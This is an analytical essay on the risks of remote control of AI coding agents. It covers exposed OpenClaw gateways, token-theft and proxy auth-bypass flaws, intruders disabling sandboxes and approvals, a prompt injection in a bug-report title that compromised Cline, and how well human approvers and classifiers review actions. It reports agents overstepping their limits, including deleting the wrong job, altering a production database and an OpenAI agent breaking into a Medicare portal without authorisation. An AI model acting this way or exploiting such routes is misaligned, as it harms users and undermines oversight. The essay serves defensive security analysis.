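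Supporters of a ban on remote control can reply that a channel for watching and stopping an agent still accepts messages from outside, so a flaw in its software could let an intruder do more than its designers intended. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

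The developer also has some brakes that work without a link to the agent. From her phone, she can log in to GitHub or her cloud provider and revoke the keys the agent is using. This would stop it from pushing code or changing the cloud account, but not from deleting files on her laptop.

The more kinds of input a remote brake accepts, the more exposed it is to attack. Remote Control accepts far more than a stop command. From a phone, a user can send photos and files, which Claude Code downloads to the laptop, and can change the model or reconnect outside tools. Hiding every control except the stop button in the app would leave the code behind the other controls in place for an attacker to probe.

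A dedicated brake could be much simpler. A small program outside the agent's sandbox could ask a server every few seconds whether the developer had pressed stop, and accept a "yes" only if it carried a valid signature from her phone. The laptop could send progress summaries without accepting any text in return. This would leave an intruder very little to exploit. But the developer could no longer type "leave billing, do the rest". If the agent got stuck at two in the morning, she could only let it continue or end the night's work.

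## What happened to agents that strangers could reach

The downside of a remote brake depends on how often strangers get into the channel. The examples so far have used an invented chance of 1% a year. The best real evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose owners exposed tens of thousands of copies to the open internet in early 2026.

OpenClaw is an AI agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. It runs continuously on the owner's laptop, home server or rented cloud machine, where it can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send email. The owner can give it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, so remote control is part of its ordinary use.

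OpenClaw's gateway is the program that receives instructions and passes them to the agent. It also serves a control page where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings. On an ordinary computer, the gateway by default accepts connections only from the same machine (loopback). The project recommends that owners who want to reach the control page from elsewhere use an SSH tunnel, which carries the page over an encrypted connection without opening the gateway's port to the internet. Many owners exposed the port anyway. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify AI agents, attributes this to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and deliberate choice.

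### Counting exposed agents

Several companies probe addresses across the internet and record the responses. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a search of such records for the titles of OpenClaw's control page found 21,639 copies on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token before they would show or do anything. The search used only OpenClaw's two older names, so it would have missed any copy whose page already had the new one.

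SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, published on 9 February, reported 40,214 copies, which the company found by matching the small icon that browsers display for the control page. Of these, 23,505 had a working control panel. The company's earlier search by page title had found 24,034 copies.

The matches behind the larger number came from 28,663 unique addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so it isn't a count of separate machines. SecurityScorecard's breakdown by hosting company covers only 4,574 addresses, and the shares it lists add up to more than 150%.

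Within days, the reported number of exposed OpenClaw instances had more than tripled. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, an article in The Register, used SecurityScorecard's count at the time of writing. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, called the figure a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. New installations may explain some of the rise, but the count on a live dashboard can also grow because its operators change what it includes.

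At a security conference in late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys for OpenClaw during an interview with VentureBeat and got almost 500,000 results. He had seen 230,000 the week before, according to Claw Times. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys but found only 63,070 copies on 31 March. CyberDesserts published its query, which counted only copies that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and had scanned since 30 March. A broader search could easily return more, but nobody can check what Maor's figure included without his query.

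| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icon of the control page | 40,214 |
| About 12 February | SecurityScorecard, as the press reported it | Live count | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Maor, as Claw Times reported it | Live Censys search, query unknown | Almost 500,000 |
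| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys search for the software, limited to recent scans | 63,070 |

In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reports that an independent count for the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 reachable agents between 27 January and 8 February, which fits the lower figures. The largest number, 605,904, comes from a public list that fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. That number deserves little weight because the list promotes a company that sells secure hosting for agents and doesn't explain how the total was counted.

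The latest count with a published method is 63,070, from 31 March. CyberDesserts compares this with February's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. The fall may be real, since many owners had read the warnings by then, but the two counts come from different companies' scans. Closing the port would also remove an agent from the count without reducing its permissions.

These scans show that exposure was common, with tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet even though the instructions included a safer route. They can't show what share of owners exposed their agents, because nobody has a reliable count of all OpenClaw installations. They also wouldn't find a Claude Code or Codex session connected through a relay, because the laptop opens no port. They are better evidence about home-made connections, and they support the worry that some developers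 would open a port themselves if their agent's maker removed the official phone link.

### Reachable, unauthenticated and compromised

Cardiet (2026), in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, separates agents that have a public address, agents that a scanner can recognise, and agents whose control page works without a valid login. Many of the agents in public search results were visible but still protected, Cardiet writes, and the real danger came from the smaller number without working authentication. Headlines, however, often described every exposed agent as one that anybody could take over.

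Suppose the developer runs OpenClaw on a rented server and opens its port, but sets a long random token. A scanner counts her agent as exposed, although a stranger who finds the page can't use it. The headline count stays the same if she removes the token, which lets anyone instruct the agent, and even if someone then uses it to steal her keys. Scanners can test whether a page responds and sometimes whether it asks for a login, but they can't detect whether a stranger has already been inside.

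The share of unprotected agents is uncertain. Hive Security reports that an independent researcher found 42,665 exposed copies in mid-February and verified 5,194 of them, or 12%, as vulnerable. It adds that 93.4% showed signs of an authentication bypass. If that percentage refers to the verified group, about 4,850 agents lacked a working login, but Hive Security concludes that tens of thousands needed no password. It also gives the wrong default port for OpenClaw and states that the software ships with authentication off, so even the 12% is only a rough estimate.

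SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 deployments, or 35.4%, as "vulnerable" to attacks that run code on the machine, after first reporting 63%. It also noted that 78% of the working control panels still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, which suggested that they lacked the latest security fixes. These figures don't measure how many agents a stranger could get into just by visiting the page, because an outdated agent can still have a token that keeps such visitors out.

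SecurityScorecard reported 549 matches with "prior breach activity". It explains that a match means the organisation hosting the agent had appeared in earlier breach records, possibly from before OpenClaw existed. Infosecurity Magazine misread the matches as a sign that attackers were already getting in. A later version of the company's page lists 53,300 matches, nearly a hundred times as many, although the number of addresses had grown by only half. A change in how the company matched its records is a more likely explanation than a wave of break-ins.

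Even a gateway that requires a token can expose data to people who don't have it. Until version 2026.4.22, anyone who could reach OpenClaw's gateway could read some of the control page's configuration without the token, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* (2026). The developers had put a login check on the other parts of the page but missed that one. They fixed it by adding the same check.

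### Why loopback was not enough

Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The number partly reflects how many people were looking, since one coordinated audit produced the first 73. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 weaknesses from users' posts and bug reports. Access problems made up 35%, exposure 18% and injection 17%. These are reported weaknesses, not break-ins, but they suggest that deciding who may do what was a harder problem for OpenClaw than any single programming error.

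Two flaws from January show how a gateway can be reachable from outside while it listens only on loopback.

OpenClaw's gateway automatically trusted any connection from its own machine as if it came from the owner. This became a problem when owners used a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to another program. If the proxy ran on the same machine as the gateway, as proxies often do, every visitor's request arrived from that machine, so the gateway could treat a stranger as the owner.

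O'Reilly (2026) describes the 26 January repair in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. Proxies normally label the requests they forward. After the repair, the gateway treated a visitor as remote if it found those labels and the owner hadn't listed any proxy as trustworthy. By October 2026 the rule was stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway with a token or password rejected protected requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine, because it couldn't tell who sent them.

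The other flaw was in the control page that the owner opened in a browser. The page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it and sent the owner's stored token to that address, so a malicious link could give the token to a stranger. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), the attack worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine, because the owner's browser was already on that machine and could relay the attacker's connection. Since version 2026.1.29, the owner has had to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects.

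A strong token would not have prevented this theft, because the owner's own software sent the token to the attacker. The project's recommended setup, an SSH tunnel to a loopback gateway, would not have prevented it either if the owner opened the malicious link in the browser she used for the control page.

OpenClaw's Mac app had a similar but less dramatic problem. It put the gateway token in the part of a web address that servers often log, and the control page kept the token in the browser's permanent storage. Miggo reports that version 2026.3.7 moved the token to a part of the address that browsers don't send to servers, and kept it only in the open tab's memory. A month earlier, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review of OpenClaw's code, had ruled out leaks through browser history because tokens did not travel in the part of the address that servers often log.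 The review's general finding that none of 59 outside claims was exploitable on the current code therefore calls for some caution.

Owners can also undo the protection of loopback by accident. Docker forwards traffic to a container's published ports by a route that many ordinary firewall rules don't cover, so an owner who blocks the gateway's port in the server's usual firewall may believe it is closed while Docker still lets visitors through. OpenClaw tells owners to add their rules earlier in Docker's route and then scan the server from outside.

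Two related tools have the same problem. ZeroClaw, another agent with a gateway, checks the gateway's address and won't listen on a public one unless the owner sets an override. But *Gateway Security* explains that ZeroClaw can also start a tunnel, which gives the gateway a public web address while it remains on loopback. The check passes even though people on the internet can now reach the gateway. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's security layer for OpenClaw, also uses loopback by default. NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* warns that an owner who turns off device authentication and then opens a tunnel can end up with a public control page that needs no login.

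Loopback keeps out a stranger who tries the machine's public address, and the scans would have missed most of the copies they found if the owners had used it. But it doesn't identify who sent a request, and a browser, proxy or tunnel can pass a stranger's request to the gateway from inside the machine. In all of these cases, an interlock that checked only whether the gateway was on loopback would have let an agent run without approval.

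### Switching off approvals through the gateway

The stolen token let an intruder turn off the agent's safeguards as well as instruct it. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, found that someone who exploited the browser flaw could change OpenClaw's configuration to "disable user confirmation", leave the sandbox and run commands directly on the host. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant* also reports that the attacker could turn off the sandbox and the confirmation of dangerous commands. GitHub's advisory lists the sandbox and the rules for the agent's tools among the settings the attacker could change.

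In the made-up figures, approval at the machine reduced the expected loss from $475 a year to $25, but an intruder who can first turn approvals off raises it back to $475. An owner who chose to approve every action would have gained almost nothing against this attack.

An interlock that checked the permission mode only at launch would not have helped, because approvals were still on then. Anthropic's phone app limits which modes a remote user can choose, but OpenClaw's gateway let anyone with the token both instruct the agent and change its limits.

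An intruder could also remove the sandbox from inside, because its settings were part of the configuration that the gateway could edit. A virtual machine that only the host controlled would have contained the agent more reliably. In a separate case, MITRE describes a researcher who reached exposed control pages and got full control inside a container. The researcher could also read the credentials for connected applications, which were in OpenClaw's configuration file, so those accounts would have been exposed even if the container had kept an intruder inside.

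An intruder can sometimes approve an agent's actions without having to turn approvals off. OpenClaw keeps pending approval requests in its gateway, and the command for answering them also goes through the gateway. Anyone who sends the shared token to the gateway's web interface gets every normal operator right, including administration and approval, even if they request fewer. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) identifies this "close coupling between gateway authentication and execution control" as a risk separate from the theft of the token.

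OpenClaw does give some connections narrower rights, but those limits have sometimes failed. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw from March in which a program with permission to send messages, but not to administer the gateway, could change the list of people allowed to instruct the agent. The gateway ran no second check on commands that arrived through its own chat function. A designer who grants the five rights separately has to enforce the separation on every route to a setting, including chat.

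In April, researchers found that the gateway failed to stop the agent from changing some protected parts of its own configuration. GitLab Advisory Database lists the sandbox rules and the gateway's login settings among them. The flaw didn't let a stranger connect directly, but a prompt injection in a web page or email could make the agent loosen those settings, including the login that protected the control channel, and the change would persist. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20, according to GitHub Advisory Database.

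Many owners ran agents without approvals, so an intruder had none to turn off. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a no-approval mode, called "YOLO", as the default for commands on the host. The February code review had found that tools needed human confirmation by default, so either the default changed in between or the review was wrong. By the summer, at least, an ordinary OpenClaw installation took remote instructions and could run commands with almost no restrictions, a combination that a ban would forbid.

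SecurityScorecard argues instead, in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, that the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access". The company is right about how intruders get in, and its argument supports securing the connection. But it also warns that an intruder inherits whatever the agent can do. The agent's autonomy determines how much the intruder can do before anyone has to approve it, so the record of exposed gateways doesn't settle the argument in favour of either position.

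### Attacks on exposed agents

The security company Pillar Security set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system and records what visitors try. It resembled an OpenClaw gateway under its earlier names. Attackers who knew the gateway's protocol arrived within minutes or hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia. They ignored the chatbot and went straight for the interface that controls the agent. Some posed as the control page to connect.

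Other sensors recorded much less. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) reports that a network of volunteer-run sensors began receiving probes for OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools on 10 March. By mid-April, the reports indicated that all the probes came from a single address. A set of decoy control pages recorded 25 events from seven sources on 4 June, none of high severity, according to *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026). On 15 June, the same decoys recorded six events, all generic probes.

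Pillar's decoy imitated the gateway's protocol early in the year, when OpenClaw was in the news. The June decoys were web pages at a handful of little-known addresses, and an attacker who scans for the gateway's port might never visit those pages. CyberDesserts cites data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which found 9,993 addresses scanning that port on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses the port too, so an unknown share of those scanners may not have been looking for OpenClaw.

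Probing is common for almost anything on the internet, but confirmed harm through exposed OpenClaw gateways is much harder to find. In the best-documented case, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who also wrote the fix for the proxy flaw, reached hundreds of control pages in January. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* classifies the case as an exercise. MITRE labels most of the techniques in its OpenClaw investigation "demonstrated", meaning researchers have shown that they work. It labels only a few "realized", including malicious add-ons and sending data out through the agent's tools.

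The security company Intruder observed attacks that led to stolen credentials and unauthorised actions by agents, according to TechIntelPro. The same report also covers exposed configuration files, prompt injection and malicious plugins, so the thefts may not all have come through an open control page. Claw Times connects a 22 February post on the criminal forum BreachForums to OpenClaw's lack of central controls, but a forum post is weak evidence of how anyone got in. SecurityScorecard found agents at addresses associated with state-backed hacking groups and called this a signal, "not proof of direct operation". In February one of its executives predicted that someone would build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from exposed agents.

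The clearest mass incident involving OpenClaw began when an attacker put hostile instructions in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding tool. An AI bot that sorted the reports followed the instructions, which gave the attacker the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw without agreeing to it, and people downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Requiring a person to approve the sorting bot's actions might have prevented this, but banning remote control would not have, because the attacker did not need to reach a control channel.

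The lack of confirmed break-ins is only mildly reassuring. Most exposed agents belong to individuals or small projects that don't monitor their logs and have no duty to report a theft. An intruder who asks an agent to read a configuration file also leaves a record that looks much like the owner's own work. But several security companies were watching exposed agents closely in early 2026, and they would probably have noticed a campaign that wiped thousands of machines.

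We therefore can't use the record to replace the invented 1%. At that rate, intruders would take over about 630 of the 63,070 agents in CyberDesserts' count within a year. If they stole quietly, 630 cases could easily go unreported, as could 60, and perhaps even several thousand. There is stronger evidence that attackers can find an unprotected gateway quickly, so an owner can't count on one going unnoticed overnight.

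### OpenClaw's later defaults

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on OpenClaw's default settings, saying they made the gateway listen on every network connection, including the public internet. But February's code review found that an ordinary installation listened only on loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine. Only the Docker set-up listened more widely, because containers need that to receive traffic. The gateway also would not start beyond loopback without a token or password. Older versions, which made up most of the exposed copies, may have been more permissive, though, according to the review.

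OpenClaw's *Security* describes current defaults that match the review's account. Since the review, the developers have made a missing or weak login harder to overlook. The set-up process creates a token even for a gateway on loopback. The gateway rejects blank tokens and the example tokens printed in the instructions, and the project's audit tool warns if a token or password has fewer than 24 characters.

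A stolen token is also less useful in a new browser than it was in January. The control page creates a device key in each browser, and the owner has to approve the browser unless it connects directly over loopback, in which case approval is still automatic. In May, OpenClaw still had an emergency setting that turned off device checks for the control page. OpenClaw described the setting as a severe security downgrade, and by October it no longer had any effect. But the shared token still gives full access to the gateway's other web interfaces.

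The developers have also added a narrower kind of remote access. A trusted plugin can let a particular person use the control page with rights that the owner has limited in advance. That person's browser never receives a credential that works directly on the gateway, and access ends when the owner revokes it. An owner could in principle use this to give a phone fewer rights than the keyboard, much as a separate brake would require.

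Owners can check for mistakes by running `openclaw security audit`. It reports two problems as critical: a gateway that listens beyond loopback without a login, and a loopback gateway that a proxy may have opened to visitors. According to OpenClaw, the tool can't fix either problem automatically, so owners have to change the settings themselves. The audit only helps people who run it, and the owners of the outdated copies in the February scans were probably among the least likely to do so.

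The audit also checks both whether strangers can trigger the agent and whether its tools would let them do serious damage. OpenClaw tells owners to deal first with any agent that is open to messages from anyone and has its tools enabled. An interlock is based on the same reasoning, but the audit only gives a warning and leaves the agent running.

For an agent with one owner, OpenClaw has in effect decided to secure the connection rather than restrict the agent's autonomy. In July, the project still described unrestricted commands on the host as the chosen default for trusted personal set-ups. Its security model assumes that everyone who can log in to the gateway is a trusted operator, and that people who don't trust one another will use separate gateways.

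OpenClaw now offers its own auto mode as a compromise. A reviewing model may approve low-risk commands one at a time, and it passes anything doubtful to a person, who can answer from Slack, Telegram or iMessage. OpenClaw recommends this mode for companies but has not made it the default: "We are not forcing that switch yet."

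## Which harms a human approving each action can stop

OpenClaw's auto mode sends doubtful commands to a person for approval. An interlock that ends bypass mode would send that person nearly every command. Either arrangement helps only if the person rejects harmful commands, and the chance of that depends on where the command came from.

### Three sources of harm

Some harm comes from the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic keeps an internal log of these. In one case a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, the agent attempted to change the structure of a production database. These agents were trying to help and had not been attacked, but they either went further than the user wanted or misjudged what the command would affect. Anthropic also lists the possibility that a model pursues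 a goal of its own, though it said it had not seen this in practice. An approver would face much the same task in that case, because the harmful command would again come from the agent itself.

In a prompt injection, the agent proposes a command because it is following instructions in something it read. The owner never asked for the command, so she may notice that it has nothing to do with the job.

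When an intruder on the control channel tells the agent to do something harmful, the command the owner is asked to approve matches an instruction in the conversation. She can catch it only if she remembers that she didn't give that instruction.

| Source of harm | Approval at the machine | Approval over the remote channel | Review by a second model | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own mistake | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices on a phone | Often stops it, but less reliably after a vague request | Almost no check |
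| Prompt injection | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices on a phone | Usually stops it | Depends on the agent resisting |
| An intruder on the control channel | Stops it if the person notices | Doesn't stop it if the intruder can approve | Stops some actions, unless he can switch the review off | Depends on the agent refusing |

### An intruder who can press "approve"

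Manual mode doesn't stop a thief who has the developer's unlocked phone, because he can approve the agent's actions himself. Suppose he types "find the cloud keys on this machine and upload them to this address". The agent writes a command, and Claude Code's permission request appears on the phone. He approves it, and the command runs a few seconds later than it would have without Manual mode.

Manual mode doesn't protect against an intruder who can also press "approve". It still helps against the other two sources of harm, because a person who plants instructions in a web page can't press "approve".

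In the earlier formula, approval at the machine cut q, the chance that a harmful action runs once an outsider has asked for it, from 95% to 5%. If an intruder can approve actions remotely, q returns to 95% for the intruder's requests, and the expected loss from intruders is $475 a year, the same as in bypass mode. The expected loss from hostile text is $50 a year, compared with $950 in bypass mode, provided the owner refuses 19 out of 20 harmful commands. The total is $525 a year, compared with $75 for approval at the machine and $1,425 for bypass mode with remote access.

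On these figures, approving from a phone is therefore worth $900 a year, all of it from catching hostile text. The stronger login from the earlier example removes most of the remainder, bringing the total down to about $98. Remote approval complements a secure connection but can't replace it.

A developer has some chance of stopping the thief if she is at her desk, but none if she is asleep. In Copilot CLI, the terminal and the remote interface are both active, and GitHub says the program uses the first response it receives to any permission request. She could therefore refuse at the keyboard before the thief approves on the phone. If she responded first half the time, he would have a 97% chance of getting at least one approval in five attempts, although she would probably end the session after the first strange request.

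GitHub could give the owner time to refuse by holding each remote approval for ten seconds and letting a refusal from either side cancel it. This would slow legitimate remote work a little and would only protect an owner who was watching the terminal.

A stronger rule would require approval on a different device from the one that sent the instruction. Some banks do this by asking customers who make a transfer on a laptop to confirm it on a phone. GitHub's same-account rule doesn't require a second device, and Copilot CLI, Codex and Claude Code all accept approval from the same phone that sent the instruction.

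The second device would need its own key. If it used the same account login, someone who stole the login could sign in twice and approve his own request. The owner would also have to keep the two devices apart, since a thief who took her bag might get both. For the developer in bed, a hardware key on the nightstand would be enough, and she would need it only when an instruction from her phone led to a risky action.

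### How closely people read the prompts

The 5% error rate in these sums was invented, and it describes a very attentive approver. Real ones appear to be much worse.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it gave 93% in an earlier account of auto mode. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse some requests. But a developer can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and she has little reason to object to a command that lists some files.

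A controlled trial gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

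The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An overnight migration could easily produce more than 50 prompts, so even a developer who stayed up to answer them would probably be approving almost everything by the end.

Human review added very little to the classifier's review. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

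The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A developer who might lose her own database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the trial to justify making auto mode the default. Still, human review would have to be several times better in real work than in the trial to match the 89%.

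Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as damage to a production system, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

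Many people who nominally approve each action have exempted the commands that matter most. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

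Users hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions across Claude Code and the company's public API. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to *the human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, up from 5%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

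The two trends make sense together if experienced users stop checking each command and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention than answering approval prompts, and it is consistent with the argument for keeping remote access as a way to stop the agent, but it doesn't help when nobody is watching.

Testers in the trial let through 86.4% of harmful commands, not the 5% assumed in the earlier calculations. At that rate, approval is barely better than bypass mode.

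| Set-up (illustrative figures) | Loss from hostile text | Loss from intruders | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode with remote access | $950 | $475 | $1,425 |
| Approval at the machine, attentive person | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| Approval over the remote channel, attentive person | $50 | $475 | $525 |
| Approval at the machine, person like the testers | $864 | $432 | $1,296 |
| Approval over the remote channel, person like the testers | $864 | $475 | $1,339 |
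| Bypass mode without remote access | $950 | $24 | $974 |

Giving up bypass mode reduces risk far more than giving up remote access if the approver is attentive, but less if the approver is like the testers. An interlock that restores approval could therefore leave a tired developer at more risk than one that disconnects her phone, and she would also have a hundred prompts to answer.

The $432 figure is probably too high, because she should be more suspicious of a strange instruction she never typed than of a single odd command in the middle of ordinary work. The table also leaves out the agent's own mistakes, which would add to every row. A good approver would reduce them whether or not a phone was connected.

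### What an approver can see on a phone

A Copilot user can respond on her phone when the agent asks to use a tool, open a file path or visit a web address. The command itself often doesn't contain enough information for her to judge it, whether she reads it on a phone or a larger screen. Anthropic reports no comparison between approvals on the two.

Suppose the phone shows a request to run `python fix_billing.py`. The request doesn't show what the script does, so the developer would have to open the script to find out, and read perhaps 200 lines on a screen that shows 20. A request to delete the folder named in the variable `$BUILD_DIR` is even harder to judge, because she needs to know what the variable contains. If it is empty, the command may delete something else.

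Anthropic gives its classifier some of the information that an approver lacks in these cases. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script itself. The classifier also blocks a forced deletion of a folder named only by a variable, unless the conversation makes clear what the variable contains. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks for any and includes the result in the classifier's input.

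A phone app could show a person the same things. For a deletion, it could list the files that would be lost and mark the ones with no other copy. For a push, it could name the repository and show whether it is public. This would probably help more than asking the developer to read the command carefully, since she could judge its effect without having to work it out from the text.

If an action's effect isn't clear, people find other ways to get past the approval prompt. The software engineer Osmani lists several in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, including squinting at the changes, asking a colleague and "just agreeing to let the agent be responsible".

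### How auto mode reviews an action

If people approve almost everything, it matters a lot whether a model, here called the classifier, does better. Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, starting with any rules the owner has written. When it enters auto mode, it sets aside rules broad enough to let any program run, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. Actions that the remaining rules don't settle go to the classifier, except the reads and project edits that skip it.

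The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. This is quick, but in a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. This second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4%.

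The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

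In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request for a clean-up as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every new version outweighed the benefits.

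An outside test found far more misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios based on routine jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%). The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, and many risky actions got past it as file edits inside the project.

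The 81% and the 17% come from tests with very different cases, so they don't contradict each other. In the ambiguous scenarios, two careful people might disagree about what the user had authorised, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. The test also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's default classifier is now Sonnet 5. But a sleepy owner's instruction, such as "clean up whatever is blocking billing", is vague in the same way, so the owner can't rely on the 89% from the trial after sending one.

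Auto mode looks stronger against deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. None succeeded in auto mode against the three models that were Anthropic's newest at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the injections in 5.83% of attempts under auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

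In that test, which model was used mattered more than which mode it ran in. Anthropic's models in bypass mode followed 0.09% of the injections, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed a far higher share even with a reviewer. The attacks had been tuned to work on an older Anthropic model, though, and attacks tuned to the current ones would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also updated auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

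If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses until someone approves the action. An owner can't change these limits. If a script launched the run and there is no way to ask anybody, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of the work.

These limits return control to whoever answers the prompt, and during a break-in that could be the intruder. He doesn't need to wait for three blocks, because the phone app lets a remote user switch a session from auto mode to Manual, which removes the classifier and sends the requests to him. Anthropic tells owners to do much the same if they want to run something the classifier will never clear, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so Manual restricts an intruder less than auto mode does.

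Manual mode is only safe if the person approving each action is the owner. This is a problem for the interlock design that lets remote users lower the agent's autonomy but not raise it, because that design relies on Manual being safe.

Anthropic could solve this by keeping the classifier on for every action that someone approves remotely. If it let through one harmful action in five, as in the earlier example, intruders would cause $100 in losses a year instead of $475. At the 11% miss rate from the trial, the hostile text it missed would cost another $110 a year, for a total of $210. The owner could no longer overrule the classifier from her phone and would have to return to her desk to do it.

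### Harm with no intruder

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involved no outsider on the control channel. In one of them, in June, an OpenAI agent got into a data service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation and accepts that its models had no authorisation.

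Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) recounts that the agent got in without a password by making the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. It reached public and non-public files, but the Australian government said that these held combined statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found the 18 June access in mid-August and told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

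A person approving each action might well have let this request through. The agent's job was to gather health data, and the request went to a public page of health statistics. To see a reason to refuse it, she would have had to read its contents and understand what they would make the server do.

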